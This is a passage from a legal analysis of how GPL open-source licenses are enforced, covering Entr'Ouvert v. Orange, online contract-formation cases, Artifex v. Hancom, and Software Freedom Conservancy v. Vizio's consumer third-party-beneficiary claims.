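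This reasoning is narrower than the American approach. The Cour de cassation held that the remedies in French contract law were too weak to satisfy the directive, and it did not analyze the GPL's wording or ask whether each term was a condition. A country with stronger contract remedies might therefore be able to treat such claims as breach of contract.

### The 2024 award

The case went back to the Paris appeal court, which ruled for Entr'Ouvert on February 14, 2024, in *Entre'Ouvert vs ORANGE* (2024). Orange argued that Lasso was not original enough for copyright because it implemented a technical standard. The court disagreed, relying partly on statements from two of Lasso's developers about the choices they made in writing it.

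Orange also said that IDMP and Lasso were independent programs. The expert had found that Lasso made up 57 percent of IDMP, which could not work on the government's website without Lasso. Orange had modified Lasso heavily to fit. The court concluded that IDMP was a work based on Lasso, so Orange should have licensed all of it under the GPL.

Orange's best argument was that it had never distributed Lasso. It had built a system for one client, the state, which ran it on a website, and it said that answers published by the open-source community had led it to believe this did not trigger the duty to share source code. The court held that selling and delivering the software to the state was distribution, and that Orange, as a professional, should have asked Entr'Ouvert if it was unsure. An IT contractor with a single customer therefore cannot assume that the GPL's duties apply only to products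 on general sale.

The court found that Orange had breached sections 2, 3, 4 and 10 of the GPL and held that the breaches amounted to infringement. It awarded €800,000 in damages, made up of €500,000 for lost income and other economic harm, €150,000 for Orange's profits and €150,000 for moral harm. Orange also had to pay €60,000 toward legal costs and had already been ordered to pay €150,000 for parasitism. *French Court Issues Damages Award for Violation of GPL* (Meeker, 2024) lists only €650,000 in damages because it leaves out the award for profits, which DLA Piper (2024) includes.

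Entr'Ouvert had asked for €4 million. The court did not explain exactly how it reached its figures, but it considered Entr'Ouvert's earlier offers, which ranged from €80,000 per processor to €3 million for a whole company. A developer that sells commercial licenses can use its prices to show what it lost. Jacobsen had no such prices, so he had to rely on an expert's estimate of what volunteers' time was worth.

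The judgment is weak on one point, where it faults Orange for not licensing IDMP as a whole to the state free of charge. *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024), a comment on the European Commission's open-source portal, correctly objects that the GPL allows companies to sell software and services built on free code. Orange would still have been liable, because it had supplied the system under its own terms and withheld the source code.

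### Four terms under the test

Neither *Jacobsen* nor *MDY* decided how every common license term should be classified, but their reasoning suggests where four of them probably fall.

A duty to credit the author is probably a condition if the license, much like the one in *Jacobsen*, allows people to distribute copies "provided that" they keep the author's name. But the Federal Circuit noted that American copyright law does not automatically give authors a right to credit, so a separate promise to thank the author on a company's website would probably be a covenant. French law gives authors a right to credit by statute. The Paris court found that Orange had violated this right by distributing the system under the name France Telecom alone. Someone who has never seen a license could also violate it.

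The GPL's duty to provide source code is probably also a condition, since section 3 of version 2 introduces it with the words "provided that". The owner's complaint is that the company distributed the program without meeting the terms. Distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, so the claim can be for infringement even if withholding source code is not itself an act of copying.

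Whether violating a ban on commercial use infringes copyright depends on the use. Someone who sells copies under a license that permits only free distribution has probably infringed. Someone who only runs the program in an office is less likely to have infringed, because the only copy they make is the one needed to run it, and *MDY* suggests that making that copy is not enough for infringement. The Commons Clause in Neo4j's license banned both selling the software, which involves distribution, and selling support services, which mostly involves work that copyright does not restrict.

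A ban on harmful use is probably a covenant, whatever words introduce it. It resembles Blizzard's rule against harassing other players, which concerned how people behaved while using the program. European law may lead to a similar result, since the Court of Justice of the EU referred only to clauses about the owner's intellectual property rights. The law firm Hannes Snellman notes that the court said little about which clauses those are.

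Some AI model licenses contain such a ban, and licensors can strengthen it in two ways. They can require anyone who distributes copies to pass on the ban. Because this duty is attached to distribution, a distributor who omits the ban may infringe. Licensors can also provide that a harmful use ends the license, and then argue that any copy the user makes afterwards is unlawful. A court might accept this argument if the user goes on to distribute copies. If the user only keeps running the program, the argument closely resembles the one the Ninth Circuit rejected in *MDY*.

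## Acceptance by use: Artifex v. Hancom and the web-terms cases

A copyright owner has to prove that the defendant agreed to the license when suing for breach of contract, but not when suing for infringement. People who download software almost never sign anything, so owners argue that users accept a license by using the software.

Whether that argument works depends mainly on notice. Someone who clicks past a license without reading it has usually agreed to it, but someone who had no reason to think there was a license usually has not. A person has actual notice of terms if they know about them, and inquiry notice if they have seen enough to make a careful person ask questions. If asking would have revealed the terms, the person also has constructive notice, and the law treats them as if they knew.

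### Terms inside the box

The leading case on people who had notice of the license terms is the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Matthew Zeidenberg bought ProCD's telephone listings on disc and resold them online. ProCD charged consumers about $150 and businesses more, and relied on the license to stop businesses from buying the cheaper consumer version.

Judge Easterbrook considered it normal to pay first and read the terms later. People buy insurance before the policy arrives. A concert ticket may carry a ban on recording on the back, and in his view "to attend is to agree." To fit all its terms on the outside of a box, a software company would have to use microscopic type or leave out more useful information.

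He also said that a seller could not hide a slip in the package saying that the buyer owed another $10,000 and then sue for it, because the buyer could return the package. Zeidenberg bought two more packages after the first, so by then he had good reason to expect the license.

Zeidenberg's company, which sold the listings, might have argued that it had never agreed to the license. Zeidenberg did not make that argument because, as Easterbrook explained, a company that was not a party to the license would have struggled to justify copying ProCD's search program onto its hard disk. A downstream party that denies agreeing to a license can lose its only permission to copy the software.

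The same court went further a year later in a case against the computer maker Gateway. A customer had ordered a computer by telephone and found the terms in the box when it arrived. The court held that the customer had accepted them by not returning the computer within 30 days. The customer had weaker notice than Zeidenberg but still received the terms.

### A link below the button

In the late 1990s Netscape gave away a web browser, Communicator, and an add-on called SmartDownload that made downloading files easier. Several users sued, alleging that the add-on secretly sent Netscape information about which files they downloaded. Netscape replied that its license required private arbitration.

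Communicator displayed its license during installation and required users to click "Yes" to continue. SmartDownload did neither, and its web page mentioned a license only below the "Download" button, where users had to scroll to see it.

In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002), the Second Circuit held that users who downloaded Netscape's software had not agreed to arbitrate, because clicking a download button does not signal agreement to a license unless the offer makes clear that it will. Netscape cited older cases that bound holders of parking tickets and warehouse receipts to printed terms they had not read, but those people had the paper in their hands. Netscape's license terms were mentioned further down the download page, and the court saw "no reason to assume that viewers will scroll down" just because a page continues.

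One of the users, Michael Fagan, was in much the same position as a downstream party. He said he had downloaded SmartDownload from ZDNet, a website with no connection to Netscape. ZDNet's pages did not mention a license, but they had a link to "more information" that led to a Netscape page, which linked to the license. Netscape disputed his account, but the court said it did not matter which site he had used, because neither gave him reasonable notice.

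The court therefore did not have to decide what would happen if Netscape's page had been clear and ZDNet's had not. Its reasoning suggests that Fagan would still have won, because the test is what a reasonable person in the user's position would have noticed, and he never visited Netscape's page.

Netscape also tried to hold Christopher Specht to the arbitration clause, although he had never used SmartDownload. He ran a website that offered files for download, and Netscape argued that he benefited when visitors used SmartDownload to fetch them. The court called this theory "too tenuous and speculative".

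### The apple stand

Register.com sold internet domain names and had to let the public look up who had registered each one. Verio, a competitor in building and running websites, sent automated queries every day to collect the contact details of Register.com's new customers, then tried to sell them its services. Each reply from Register.com included a notice forbidding use of the data for mass marketing by mail, telephone or email.

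In *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), Verio argued that it could not have agreed to terms that appeared only after it had received the data. The Second Circuit thought this might have been persuasive if Verio had made only a few queries, but Verio had made them daily and admitted that it knew the terms. The court compared Verio to a visitor who bites into an apple at a roadside stand and then sees a sign pricing apples at 50 cents. The visitor may owe nothing for that apple, but cannot keep coming back and taking more without paying.

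Verio also said it had rejected the terms. The court answered that Verio could either take the data on Register.com's terms or not take it. Forming an online contract often requires clicking "I agree", but not when someone knowingly takes a benefit offered only on certain terms.

The decision upheld a preliminary injunction, so the court found only that Register.com was likely to win on its contract claim. Fred Parker, one of the three judges, had been assigned to write the opinion but changed his mind while drafting it and came to doubt that Verio had made a contract. He died before the decision, and his colleagues published his draft as an appendix.

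Verio had also pointed out that Register.com's restrictions broke a promise to ICANN, the organization that oversees domain names. Verio could not enforce that promise, because the contract with ICANN said that it created no obligations to outsiders. Other downstream parties may likewise have no right to enforce a promise made further up the chain, even if it would help them.

The apple stand comparison is less convincing when software arrives through someone else. Verio went back to Register.com's own computers each day and took what Register.com was offering. Macy's knew about the price notice in *The Castaway*, but it had bought the books from others and promised the publisher nothing. Someone who gets software from a third party can likewise know about a license term without accepting an offer from the person who wrote it.

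### "Continue", "Continue", "Redeem now"

Courts sort online agreements by how the user supposedly accepts them. The names come from "shrinkwrap", the plastic around a software box.

| Type | What counts as accepting | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Browsing a site that has terms somewhere on it | Courts usually refuse to enforce the terms |
| Sign-in wrap | Signing up on a page that links to the terms | Depends on the page's design and wording |
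| Clickwrap | Ticking a box or clicking "I agree" | Courts routinely enforce the terms |
| Scrollwrap | Scrolling through all the terms, then clicking | Courts usually enforce the terms |

The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) was about a sign-in wrap. In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla paid $39 for a trial subscription to gyms and fitness classes. The subscription would renew at $79 a month. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms, and later resumed. She sued over the resumed charges, and ClassPass said she had agreed to arbitration.

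The court applied a two-part test under California law. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement to them.

Chabolla had passed through three screens with a link to the terms. On the first, small gray text said that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing, but it sat below a separate button for signing up with Facebook, where the court thought someone signing up by email would probably not look. The second screen said "By signing up you agree", but its only button read "Continue". The third said "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button marked "Redeem now", without explaining that pressing it meant agreeing. Two of the three judges held that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one", so there was no contract.

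Judge Bybee dissented, pointing out that Chabolla had seen three notices, clicked three times and entered her card details, and that the court had recently enforced terms on similar pages, including Ticketmaster's. His objection has some force, because few people would expect a monthly subscription to have no terms. The majority answered that ClassPass could have solved the problem with one clear sentence beside the button.

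Less than two months later, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for another website in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025). According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, one judge urged the court to revisit its precedents and find a "more sensical approach." The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025) that the whole system of "wraps" is "trash."

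These cases involved consumers, and a court might expect more from a business. But the judges in *Chabolla* agreed that there must be a notice and disagreed only about how clear it must be. A person whose copy of a program came with no license and no link has a much easier argument than the plaintiff in that case did.

### Ghostscript in an office suite

Artifex licenses Ghostscript, a program that interprets PDF files so a computer can display or print them. Until 2013, companies could use it for free under the GPL or pay for a commercial license that let them keep their own code closed. Artifex then replaced the GPL with the AGPL as the free option.

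Hancom, a South Korean company, built Ghostscript into its Hangul word processor and its office suite. It sold these products from March 2008 until August 2016 without buying a commercial license or offering the source code. Hancom stated on its website that the suite used Ghostscript and complied with version 3 of the GPL. Artifex learned of this in May 2016 from a sales partner in South Korea, tried to settle, and then sued for copyright infringement and breach of contract.

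In *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc.* (2017), Hancom asked the court to dismiss the contract claim because it had never signed the GPL. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California refused that April. Artifex had alleged that Hancom used Ghostscript, had no commercial license, and said publicly that it was using the program under the GPL. Corley held that these allegations, if true, were enough to plead a contract.

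The statement on the website was probably the most important of them, because a company that advertises its compliance with a license can hardly say it had no notice of it. That reasoning does not apply to a downstream company that has made no such statement.

Corley was too broad when she wrote that, under the GPL, a user who does not buy a commercial license agrees to the GPL's terms. Section 9 of version 3 treats only modifying or propagating a program as acceptance, not running it. Read literally, her sentence would make everyone who opened a PDF with a free copy of Ghostscript a party to a contract. In a later order she described the choices more accurately: a company could buy a license, use Ghostscript under the GPL without changing or distributing it, or distribute it and make the resulting product open source.

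Hancom also argued that copyright law preempted the contract claim, as the same court had held in *Jacobsen*. Corley was not persuaded, citing the Texas ruling that a duty to disclose source code goes beyond anything in copyright law. She said Hancom had not explained why the GPL's duty was different.

Her second reason matters for international supply chains. American copyright law does not cover infringement that takes place entirely abroad, so it does not displace a contract claim about that conduct. If Artifex could prove a contract, it might recover for sales in South Korea that its American copyright claim could not cover.

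Artifex had also asked for an order requiring Hancom to give its customers the complete source code. Corley let the request stand for the time being, but called the chance that a court would grant it "extremely dubious".

### The price of a free license

Hancom then filed a motion to limit what it might owe, and conceded for that motion only that it had broken the license. California law does not let people recover more for a breach of contract than they would have gained if both sides had kept to the contract. Hancom argued that Artifex had lost nothing because the GPL was free.

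Corley rejected the argument in September 2017, in a second order in *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc* (2017). She held that a jury could use the price of a commercial license to estimate what the breach had cost Artifex. She relied on a California case in which a company had received confidential information for free, under an agreement that restricted how the company could use it. When the company broke the agreement, it owed what a license to use the information would have cost. Corley also held that Artifex might be able to claim the benefit Hancom gained from the breach.

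The commercial license fee is a fair starting point for measuring Artifex's damages, because a company that wanted to keep its code closed would have had to buy that license or do without Ghostscript. Hancom's argument still had some merit, since if Hancom had complied with the GPL, Artifex would have received no fee, only the benefit of seeing Hancom's software become open source.

Hancom also argued that the GPL had ended automatically in March 2008, when Hancom first sold a product without the source code, so there was no contract left to break after that. Corley doubted this because the GPL's termination clause refers only to a violator's rights, and the violator's duties include keeping an offer of source code open for at least three years. Artifex argued that Hancom had also entered a new agreement by downloading a newer version of Ghostscript, which it began using in April 2011. Corley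 left the point for trial because the facts were unclear.

If Hancom had been right, a company could have limited its liability under the contract by breaching it on the first day. Hancom would also have been admitting to more than eight years of distribution without permission.

Artifex and Hancom settled without a trial. Artifex announced the confidential settlement on December 5, 2017 (Klein, 2017, *Artifex and Hancom Reach Settlement Over Ghostscript Open Source Dispute*). Artifex also settled a later suit against a title insurance company over another of its programs (Klein, 2018, *Artifex and First National Title Insurance Company Reach Settlement*).

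Corley made both rulings before trial, and in neither did she find that Hancom had accepted the GPL or owed Artifex any money. Wilson Sonsini's *Court Ruling Supports Contractual and Statutory Enforcement of Open Source Software Licenses* described the April order as confirming that owners "may be able to" sue under both contract and copyright law. WP Tavern's *U.S. District Court Denies Pre-Trial Motion to Dismiss GPL Infringement Case* stressed that the order did not settle whether copyleft licenses are enforceable. The case is evidence of how a judge might treat a company that knew about the GPL, but it is not a precedent for binding companies that were unaware of the license.

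### A permission or a contract?

The FSF's traditional view is that the GPL is only a permission. Eben Moglen (2001), the FSF's lawyer, wrote that he enforced the license all the time, even though people doubted it could be done. Jones (2003), in *The GPL Is a License, not a Contract*, quotes his comparison of the GPL to a dinner invitation. An invited guest is not trespassing, but has not promised the host anything either. Moglen said the GPL similarly permits people to copy and distribute a program within certain limits, and anyone who exceeds them acts without permission.

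Jones adds the example of fishing in someone's pond. The owner's permission alone does not create a contract, but there is one if the visitor promises half the catch in return.

The lawyer Rod Dixon replied to the dinner example that the invitation could also be an offer, which the guest accepts by turning up. Artifex argued something close to this about the GPL. Sapna Kumar, in *Enforcing the GNU GPL*, took a middle position, calling the GPL a failed contract that lacks only consideration. She proposed enforcing it through copyright law and promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts enforce some promises that other people have relied on. Corley disagreed about consideration because, in her view, Artifex gave away Ghostscript in exchange for users making their own software open source.

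The FSF's view appeals to developers mainly because it leaves them little to prove. They do not have to show that anyone agreed to the GPL or gave anything in return, and they can rely on one federal statute instead of each state's contract law. The view also reassures companies, because copyright law does not let a court order them to publish their own code. But under this view, developers have no contract claim for sales abroad, and customers who want the source code have no contract to rely on.

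One of Jones's readers worried that if the GPL is only a permission, a developer might be able to withdraw it from people who had built their own work on the program. A contract would give those people a better defense. Version 3 of the GPL says that its permissions are irrevocable as long as the recipient meets the conditions, but a court that saw the GPL as a bare permission might not treat that promise as binding. Version 2 makes no such promise.

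A defendant may have reasons to prefer either view. Contract damages may be small, as Katzer hoped when he argued that he had at most broken a contract. But a contract also brings the risk, however slight, that a court will order the defendant to release source code. Hancom later opposed the contract claim against it.

The disagreement is partly about words, because the GPL can be a permission for everyone and also a contract with those who accept it. According to a reader's comment on TechnoLlama's *A licence or a contract*, French lawyers who adapted the Creative Commons licenses settled on the term "contrats de licence", or license contracts. Another reader there, Karl-Friedrich Lenz, noted the practical weakness of the contract view: it may be unclear what act counts as acceptance. That problem was manageable in Hancom's case because the company named the GPL on its website, but it is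 much harder to solve for someone who has never heard of the license.

### When the supplier removes every notice

Suppose a company in Ohio makes label printers and buys a PDF module from a supplier at an ordinary price. The supplier built the module from an old GPL version of Ghostscript but deleted the license, the copyright notices and every mention of Ghostscript. The printer company copies the module into its software and sells 5,000 printers without providing the source code. Artifex recognizes its program and sues.

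The contract claim should fail. American contract law treats conduct as agreement only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may take it that way, and the printer company thought it was using code it had paid for. Artifex would point to section 9, under which anyone who propagates the program indicates acceptance of the license, but that clause cannot turn conduct into acceptance when the person has no reason to know about it.

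The earlier cases don't help Artifex either. Zeidenberg saw the license on his screen, Verio admitted that it knew the terms, and Hancom claimed to be following the GPL. The printer company is more like Fagan, but even Fagan could have found Netscape's license by following two links.

Artifex's best reply is that a business should ask where its code comes from. The courts in Munich and Frankfurt were sympathetic to that idea and thought it enough that the GPL was easy to find online. American inquiry notice, however, depends on what the person actually saw. If one of the company's engineers had noticed "Ghostscript" in an error message, the company might have had to investigate. Buying an ordinary component from an ordinary supplier probably does not create that duty.

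The copyright claim doesn't depend on any of this. The company made 5,000 copies of Artifex's program without meeting the GPL's conditions, and its supplier had no power to permit that. The company's ignorance may reduce the damages but is no defense.

Suppose that Artifex sends the company a letter enclosing the GPL, and the company keeps selling printers. The company now has actual notice, so Artifex could use the apple stand analogy to argue that every further sale is an acceptance. The company could answer that it never took anything from Artifex and that it rejects the license. Under section 9, rejecting the license would make it an infringer. The letter would also make it much easier for Artifex to prove willful infringement, which can lead to much higher damages.

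## Buyers who enforce the license: Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

In most of these disputes, a copyright owner wanted to enforce a license against someone who wanted to escape it. But a buyer may also have good reason to enforce the license, for example to demand a television's source code from its manufacturer.

The buyer does not own the copyright, so they cannot sue for infringement, and they were not a party to any agreement between the developers and the manufacturer. To enforce the license, they need either a rule that lets outsiders enforce other people's contracts or a promise that the manufacturer made directly to them. The Software Freedom Conservancy relies on both in a California lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. Steck v. AVM, a case in Berlin, involved the first argument but ended without a ruling on it.

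### Six deliveries of source code

Software Freedom Conservancy began buying Vizio televisions, which run on Linux, in 2018. According to its page about the case, it wanted to develop an open version of the operating system that owners could customize and that would not track their viewing to show them advertisements. Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, counts more than a dozen packages in the televisions under the GPL or the LGPL.

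The two sides had been in contact since August 2018, according to the law firm Proskauer. Vizio sent source code several times, but heise online's *TV Software* reports that it was always incomplete or would not compile. The marketing news site PPC Land counts six failed attempts. Kühn complains that Vizio also left out the scripts for compiling and installing the programs, as well as object code, the compiled pieces that a user needs to connect Vizio's own programs to a modified LGPL library.

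The Conservancy sued Vizio in state court in Orange County on October 19, 2021. It asked for specific performance, a remedy not available in an infringement suit, and did not ask for money.

### A defendant who wanted a condition

Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that the contract claim was really a copyright claim. If so, federal law preempted the contract claim, and the Conservancy, which was suing as a customer, had no copyright claim to bring instead.

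The federal court sent the case back to state court in May 2022. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying and distributing a work, whereas the Conservancy wanted Vizio to hand over source code. The court wrote that a right to receive source code would appear to be "the very opposite" of the owner's exclusive rights. It found the Texas ruling in the Versata dispute persuasive. That ruling had treated the duty to disclose source code as an "extra element" that copyright lacks.

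The state court did not have to follow that decision, so Vizio tried again. It pointed out that the GPL allows distribution "provided that" the source code or an offer of it comes with the program. Under *Jacobsen v. Katzer* those words create a condition, and breaking a condition is infringement, which only the developers can pursue. Katzer had argued the reverse, that he had broken a promise at most, because the copyright owner was suing him. A company sued by its own customer is better off if the violation counts as infringement, because the customer cannot sue for that.

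Judge Sandy Leal rejected the argument in December 2023 and denied Vizio summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023) applied California's version of the extra element test, under which a contract claim survives if it rests on a promise that creates a right copyright law does not provide. In March 2024 Leal threw out Vizio's preemption defense. The federal judge in *Artifex* had not been persuaded by that defense either.

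Vizio is probably right that "provided that" introduces a condition, but a licensee can also promise to meet that condition, and one that fails to do so both infringes and breaks its promise. It is harder for the Conservancy to show where Vizio made such a promise. A clause that begins "You may" grants a permission and doesn't obviously create an obligation. The license's preamble is more helpful to the Conservancy because it includes the instruction that distributors "must give the recipients all the rights that you have."

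In December, Leal declined to end the case, and three months later held that a trial was needed to decide whether consumers can enforce the GPL as third-party beneficiaries. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge dismisses Vizio's call for summary judgment* (2024) overstated the December order by reading it as agreement that they can. heise online overstated the rulings in much the same way. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) more accurately described the beneficiary question as one that the case might now resolve.

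### Who counts as a beneficiary

Many people benefit from contracts they cannot enforce. If a restaurant hires a builder to add a terrace, the shop next door may gain customers, but it cannot sue the builder for finishing late.

California's Supreme Court set out a three-part test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must show that:

1. they would in fact benefit from the contract;
2. giving them that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties; and
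3. letting them sue is consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

In that case, an employee sued the payroll company her employer had hired, claiming it had miscalculated her wages. The court did not let her enforce the payroll contract.

The Conservancy asked Leal to rule that it passed this test. Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024) records that Vizio did not dispute the first two parts. This was a large concession but hard to avoid, because the GPL's preamble says the license is meant to ensure that people can get the source code. The parties argued about the third part.

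The Conservancy relied on the license's text. The license is meant to get source code to recipients, and a suit by a recipient who did not get it directly serves that purpose. Section 3 even requires a distributor that does not include the source to offer it to "any third party."

Vizio answered that an ordinary company using GPL software expects copyright holders to enforce the license, not everyone who buys a television. Its main evidence was an FAQ on the GNU Project's website. The FAQ's answer to the question of who has the power to enforce the GPL is the copyright holders, since the GPL "is a copyright license."

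### The FAQ

Leal excluded the FAQ in December 2023 as hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. The FSF wrote the GPL but was not a party to the case, and Vizio had no evidence of who ran the FAQ's website.

Vizio offered the FAQ again in the next round, saying it was meant only to show what an ordinary licensee would think, not to prove who can enforce the GPL. It also pointed to the FSF's logos and copyright notices on the site. This time Leal overruled the Conservancy's objections and relied on the FAQ in finding that the beneficiary question needed a trial.

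Vizio had also found statements by the Conservancy itself. In 2012 Kühn, then its president, had written that "the parties who may enforce are copyright holders." In a guide they published together, the Conservancy and the FSF called copyright holders "ultimately the sole authorities" for protecting users' rights.

The Conservancy replied that none of this is in the license, and that much of it appeared long after the license did. American courts try to read a standard contract the same way for everyone who uses it, whatever each of them knows, so a company that had studied the FAQ should have the same contract as one that had never seen it.

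These old statements are embarrassing for the Conservancy, but they should probably not decide the case. As the California Supreme Court explained it, the third part of the test concerns how lawsuits by outsiders would affect what the parties were trying to achieve, not whether the parties foresaw such lawsuits. The FAQ is about who can enforce a copyright, which is a different question. Also, thousands of developers, not the FSF, licensed Linux to Vizio. They used a form the FSF had written, but their expectations matter at least as much as the FSF's.

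The payroll case also helps Vizio less than it seems to, because an underpaid employee can still claim her wages from her employer, while a television owner can get Vizio's version of the source code only from Vizio. The developers could sue, but they may have no interest in one model of television, and even if they won under copyright law, the court would not order Vizio to publish the code.

Vizio has a point about what companies expected. When it began selling these televisions, no American court had decided a case like this in a customer's favor, and the best-known enforcers of the GPL were saying that enforcement was up to copyright holders. A jury could reasonably find that a company would not have expected claims from millions of households.

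The theory also requires the GPL to be a contract, so it would fail if a court took the FSF's traditional view that the license is only a permission.

If the theory succeeds, it will help people who have never heard of the GPL, because a beneficiary does not have to sign a contract or know about it when the parties make it. A television owner could therefore claim source code under the license without owing anything under it, as long as they did not copy or distribute the software.

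### An offer in the settings menu

In March 2024, Leal had a second reason for refusing to rule that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code. The license lets a distributor provide a written offer of the code instead of the code itself, and the Conservancy had not proved that Vizio failed to make such an offer or failed to honor one.

In a menu on its televisions called "License List," Vizio mentions the GPL and states that "VIZIO offers to provide applicable source code upon request" for a processing fee. In April 2023 the Conservancy's systems administrator asked for the code in a live chat with Vizio's customer support. The Conservancy argued that this was an ordinary contract, in which Vizio made an offer and a customer accepted it.

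In Orange County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings* (2025), posted on December 4, Leal leaned toward the Conservancy on this point. California judges often post tentative rulings before a hearing to show the lawyers how they are inclined to rule. Under this one, Vizio would have to give the Conservancy the complete source code for the GPL and LGPL software on one model, the D32h-J09.

Vizio had objected that the Conservancy's complaint never mentioned a direct contract, but Leal found that it contained enough to support the claim, including a description of the menu. Vizio also said it was unclear whether the administrator had been acting for the Conservancy. Leal answered that an employee can make a contract for an employer without naming the employer. The Conservancy had earlier called the same offer invalid because ordinary users would struggle to find it, but a party may argue inconsistent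 alternatives.

Leal was inclined to deny the Conservancy's wider request for a ruling that the GPL itself obliges Vizio to give every purchaser either the source code or a written offer of it. In *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025), the Conservancy welcomed the ruling but noted that it was not final.

Under the direct theory, Vizio made a promise to its own customers and one of them accepted it. This avoids most of the difficult questions, including whether the GPL is a contract, who the parties to it are, and what the FSF thought in 1991.

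But this theory works only if the manufacturer has offered its customers the source code. A company that deletes the license and every mention of the GPL from its products has made no such offer, so the theory is most useful against companies that made some attempt to comply. A manufacturer can also choose the wording of its offer, and might argue that "applicable source code" means less than the GPL requires.

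### Putting modified software back on the television

Source code is more useful to a device's owner if they can install a modified version. Under version 2 of the GPL, complete source code includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". Vizio asked the court to rule that it did not have to supply what customers need to reinstall modified software on the same television and keep the television working properly.

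Leal agreed on December 23, 2025. Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) held that the license unambiguously requires Vizio to supply the source code so that people can change it and use it "in other applications," but does not require Vizio to ensure that a television still works after they reinstall the code on it. The drafters could have written such a duty if they had wanted one. Version 3 requires installation information for some products, and Vizio cited that rule as evidence that version 2 does not.

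The Software Freedom Conservancy replied the next day, in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), that it had never claimed otherwise. It compared the television to a laptop sold with Windows. Someone who replaces Windows with Linux does not expect Microsoft Word to keep running. Similarly, a customer who installs modified software may lose Vizio's television application but should still have a working Linux system.

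This is mostly fair, but the Conservancy had given Vizio a reason to file the motion. When Vizio asked during the case what it had to supply, the Conservancy answered that an ordinarily skilled person should be able to install the program on the same device with "all features of the original program" retained. That sentence refers to the GPL program, not the whole television, but Leal read it as covering both.

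The ruling does not decide whether Vizio must hand over the scripts it used to install the software, even if using them means losing other functions. The Conservancy still says it must. Leal's explanation makes this harder to argue, because people who only want the code for other products have little use for instructions on installing it in a Vizio television. But the explanation also gives the word "installation" in the license very little effect.

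### Waiting for a jury

The trial was due to begin on January 12, 2026. Four days earlier, Leal postponed the final pretrial hearing to January 26 because the court was still busy with a trial in a case from 2020, according to Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2026). Kühn writes that the clerk called the Conservancy's lawyers at 8:15 a.m. on January 26, 45 minutes before the hearing, to postpone it again.

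On February 17 Leal decided that both theories had to go to trial, so the Conservancy did not get the ruling that Leal had leaned toward in December. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that the beneficiary question depended partly on disputed evidence about the intent and scope of the license. On the direct contract, the parties disagreed about when the request was made and by whom. The timing is a problem for the Conservancy because the live chat took place 18 months after it sued.

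PPC Land reported that a jury trial would begin on August 10, 2026, but it appears to have been delayed. In early December the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026," and the latest news on its home page included no verdict.

At trial the Conservancy will have to prove that there was a contract, that Vizio broke it, and that the Conservancy suffered harm as a result. Baker Botts expects harm to be difficult to prove because the Conservancy wants source code, not money, although the court could order Vizio to supply the code. Only a published decision on appeal would bind other courts, and that could take several more years.

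### A French customer who won

A customer had already won a case over the GPL in Paris in 2009. AFPA, a large French organization for adult vocational training, had hired the company Edu4 to equip its classrooms with computers. The systems included VNC, a GPL program that lets one person see and control another's screen. Edu4 had replaced VNC's copyright notices with its own and deleted the license text, and it did not supply the source code.

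The Paris appeal court held that Edu4 had failed to meet its obligations to AFPA, partly because what it delivered did not comply with the GPL. None of VNC's authors took part in the case. Free software groups celebrated the ruling as proof that users can enforce the license.

The Edu4 case offers less support to someone in the Conservancy's position. AFPA had its own contract with Edu4, so it did not need to claim rights as a beneficiary of someone else's. The court treated the missing notices and license text as defects in what AFPA had ordered. Someone who buys a television from a shop usually has no such contract with the manufacturer.

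The case is still useful to business customers. A company that orders a system containing GPL code can write license compliance into the purchase contract and sue under that contract if the supplier doesn't comply. The French state could have tried the same against Orange over Lasso. A household buying a single television can't negotiate such a term, so the beneficiary theory matters more to consumers.

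### More enforcers, fewer users?

If the Conservancy wins on the beneficiary theory, every buyer of a device containing GPL software might be able to sue. Some people worry that companies will respond by avoiding such software.

Orrick's *Open Source Software Licenses* (2023) warned that a decision for the Conservancy would make breaking a license significantly riskier, through both legal defense costs and court orders to disclose code. The law firm expected AI to increase the risk further, because programs that can reverse engineer software would help outsiders detect GPL code in products. It also noted that the Conservancy had accused the tractor maker John Deere of similar violations. Washington (2026), in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*, extended the point to carmakers, whose dashboards also run on open-source software.

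Readers of *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022) disagreed about the likely effect. One wrote that any company that cares about the law can easily comply, and that the shock would hit cheap suppliers that don't care. Another predicted that businesses would "refuse even harder to incorporate copyleft code."

A win for the Conservancy would not add to what the license requires. Vizio already had a duty to the developers to comply with the GPL, and a company that supplies complete source code has little to fear from a customer who asks for it. Unlike copyright owners, customers cannot claim statutory damages or stop sales for infringement, and their actual losses are usually small, so someone like Patrick McHardy who might want to make an income from enforcement would gain little from the beneficiary theory.

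But having more enforcers burdens even companies that mean well. Developers can agree to give a manufacturer three months to fix a problem, as the community's enforcement principles encourage, but that might not stop a customer from suing in the meantime. A settlement with one customer does not bind the next. The dispute over installation scripts also shows that it is not always clear what complete source code includes, so a company acting in good faith could still have to defend itself.

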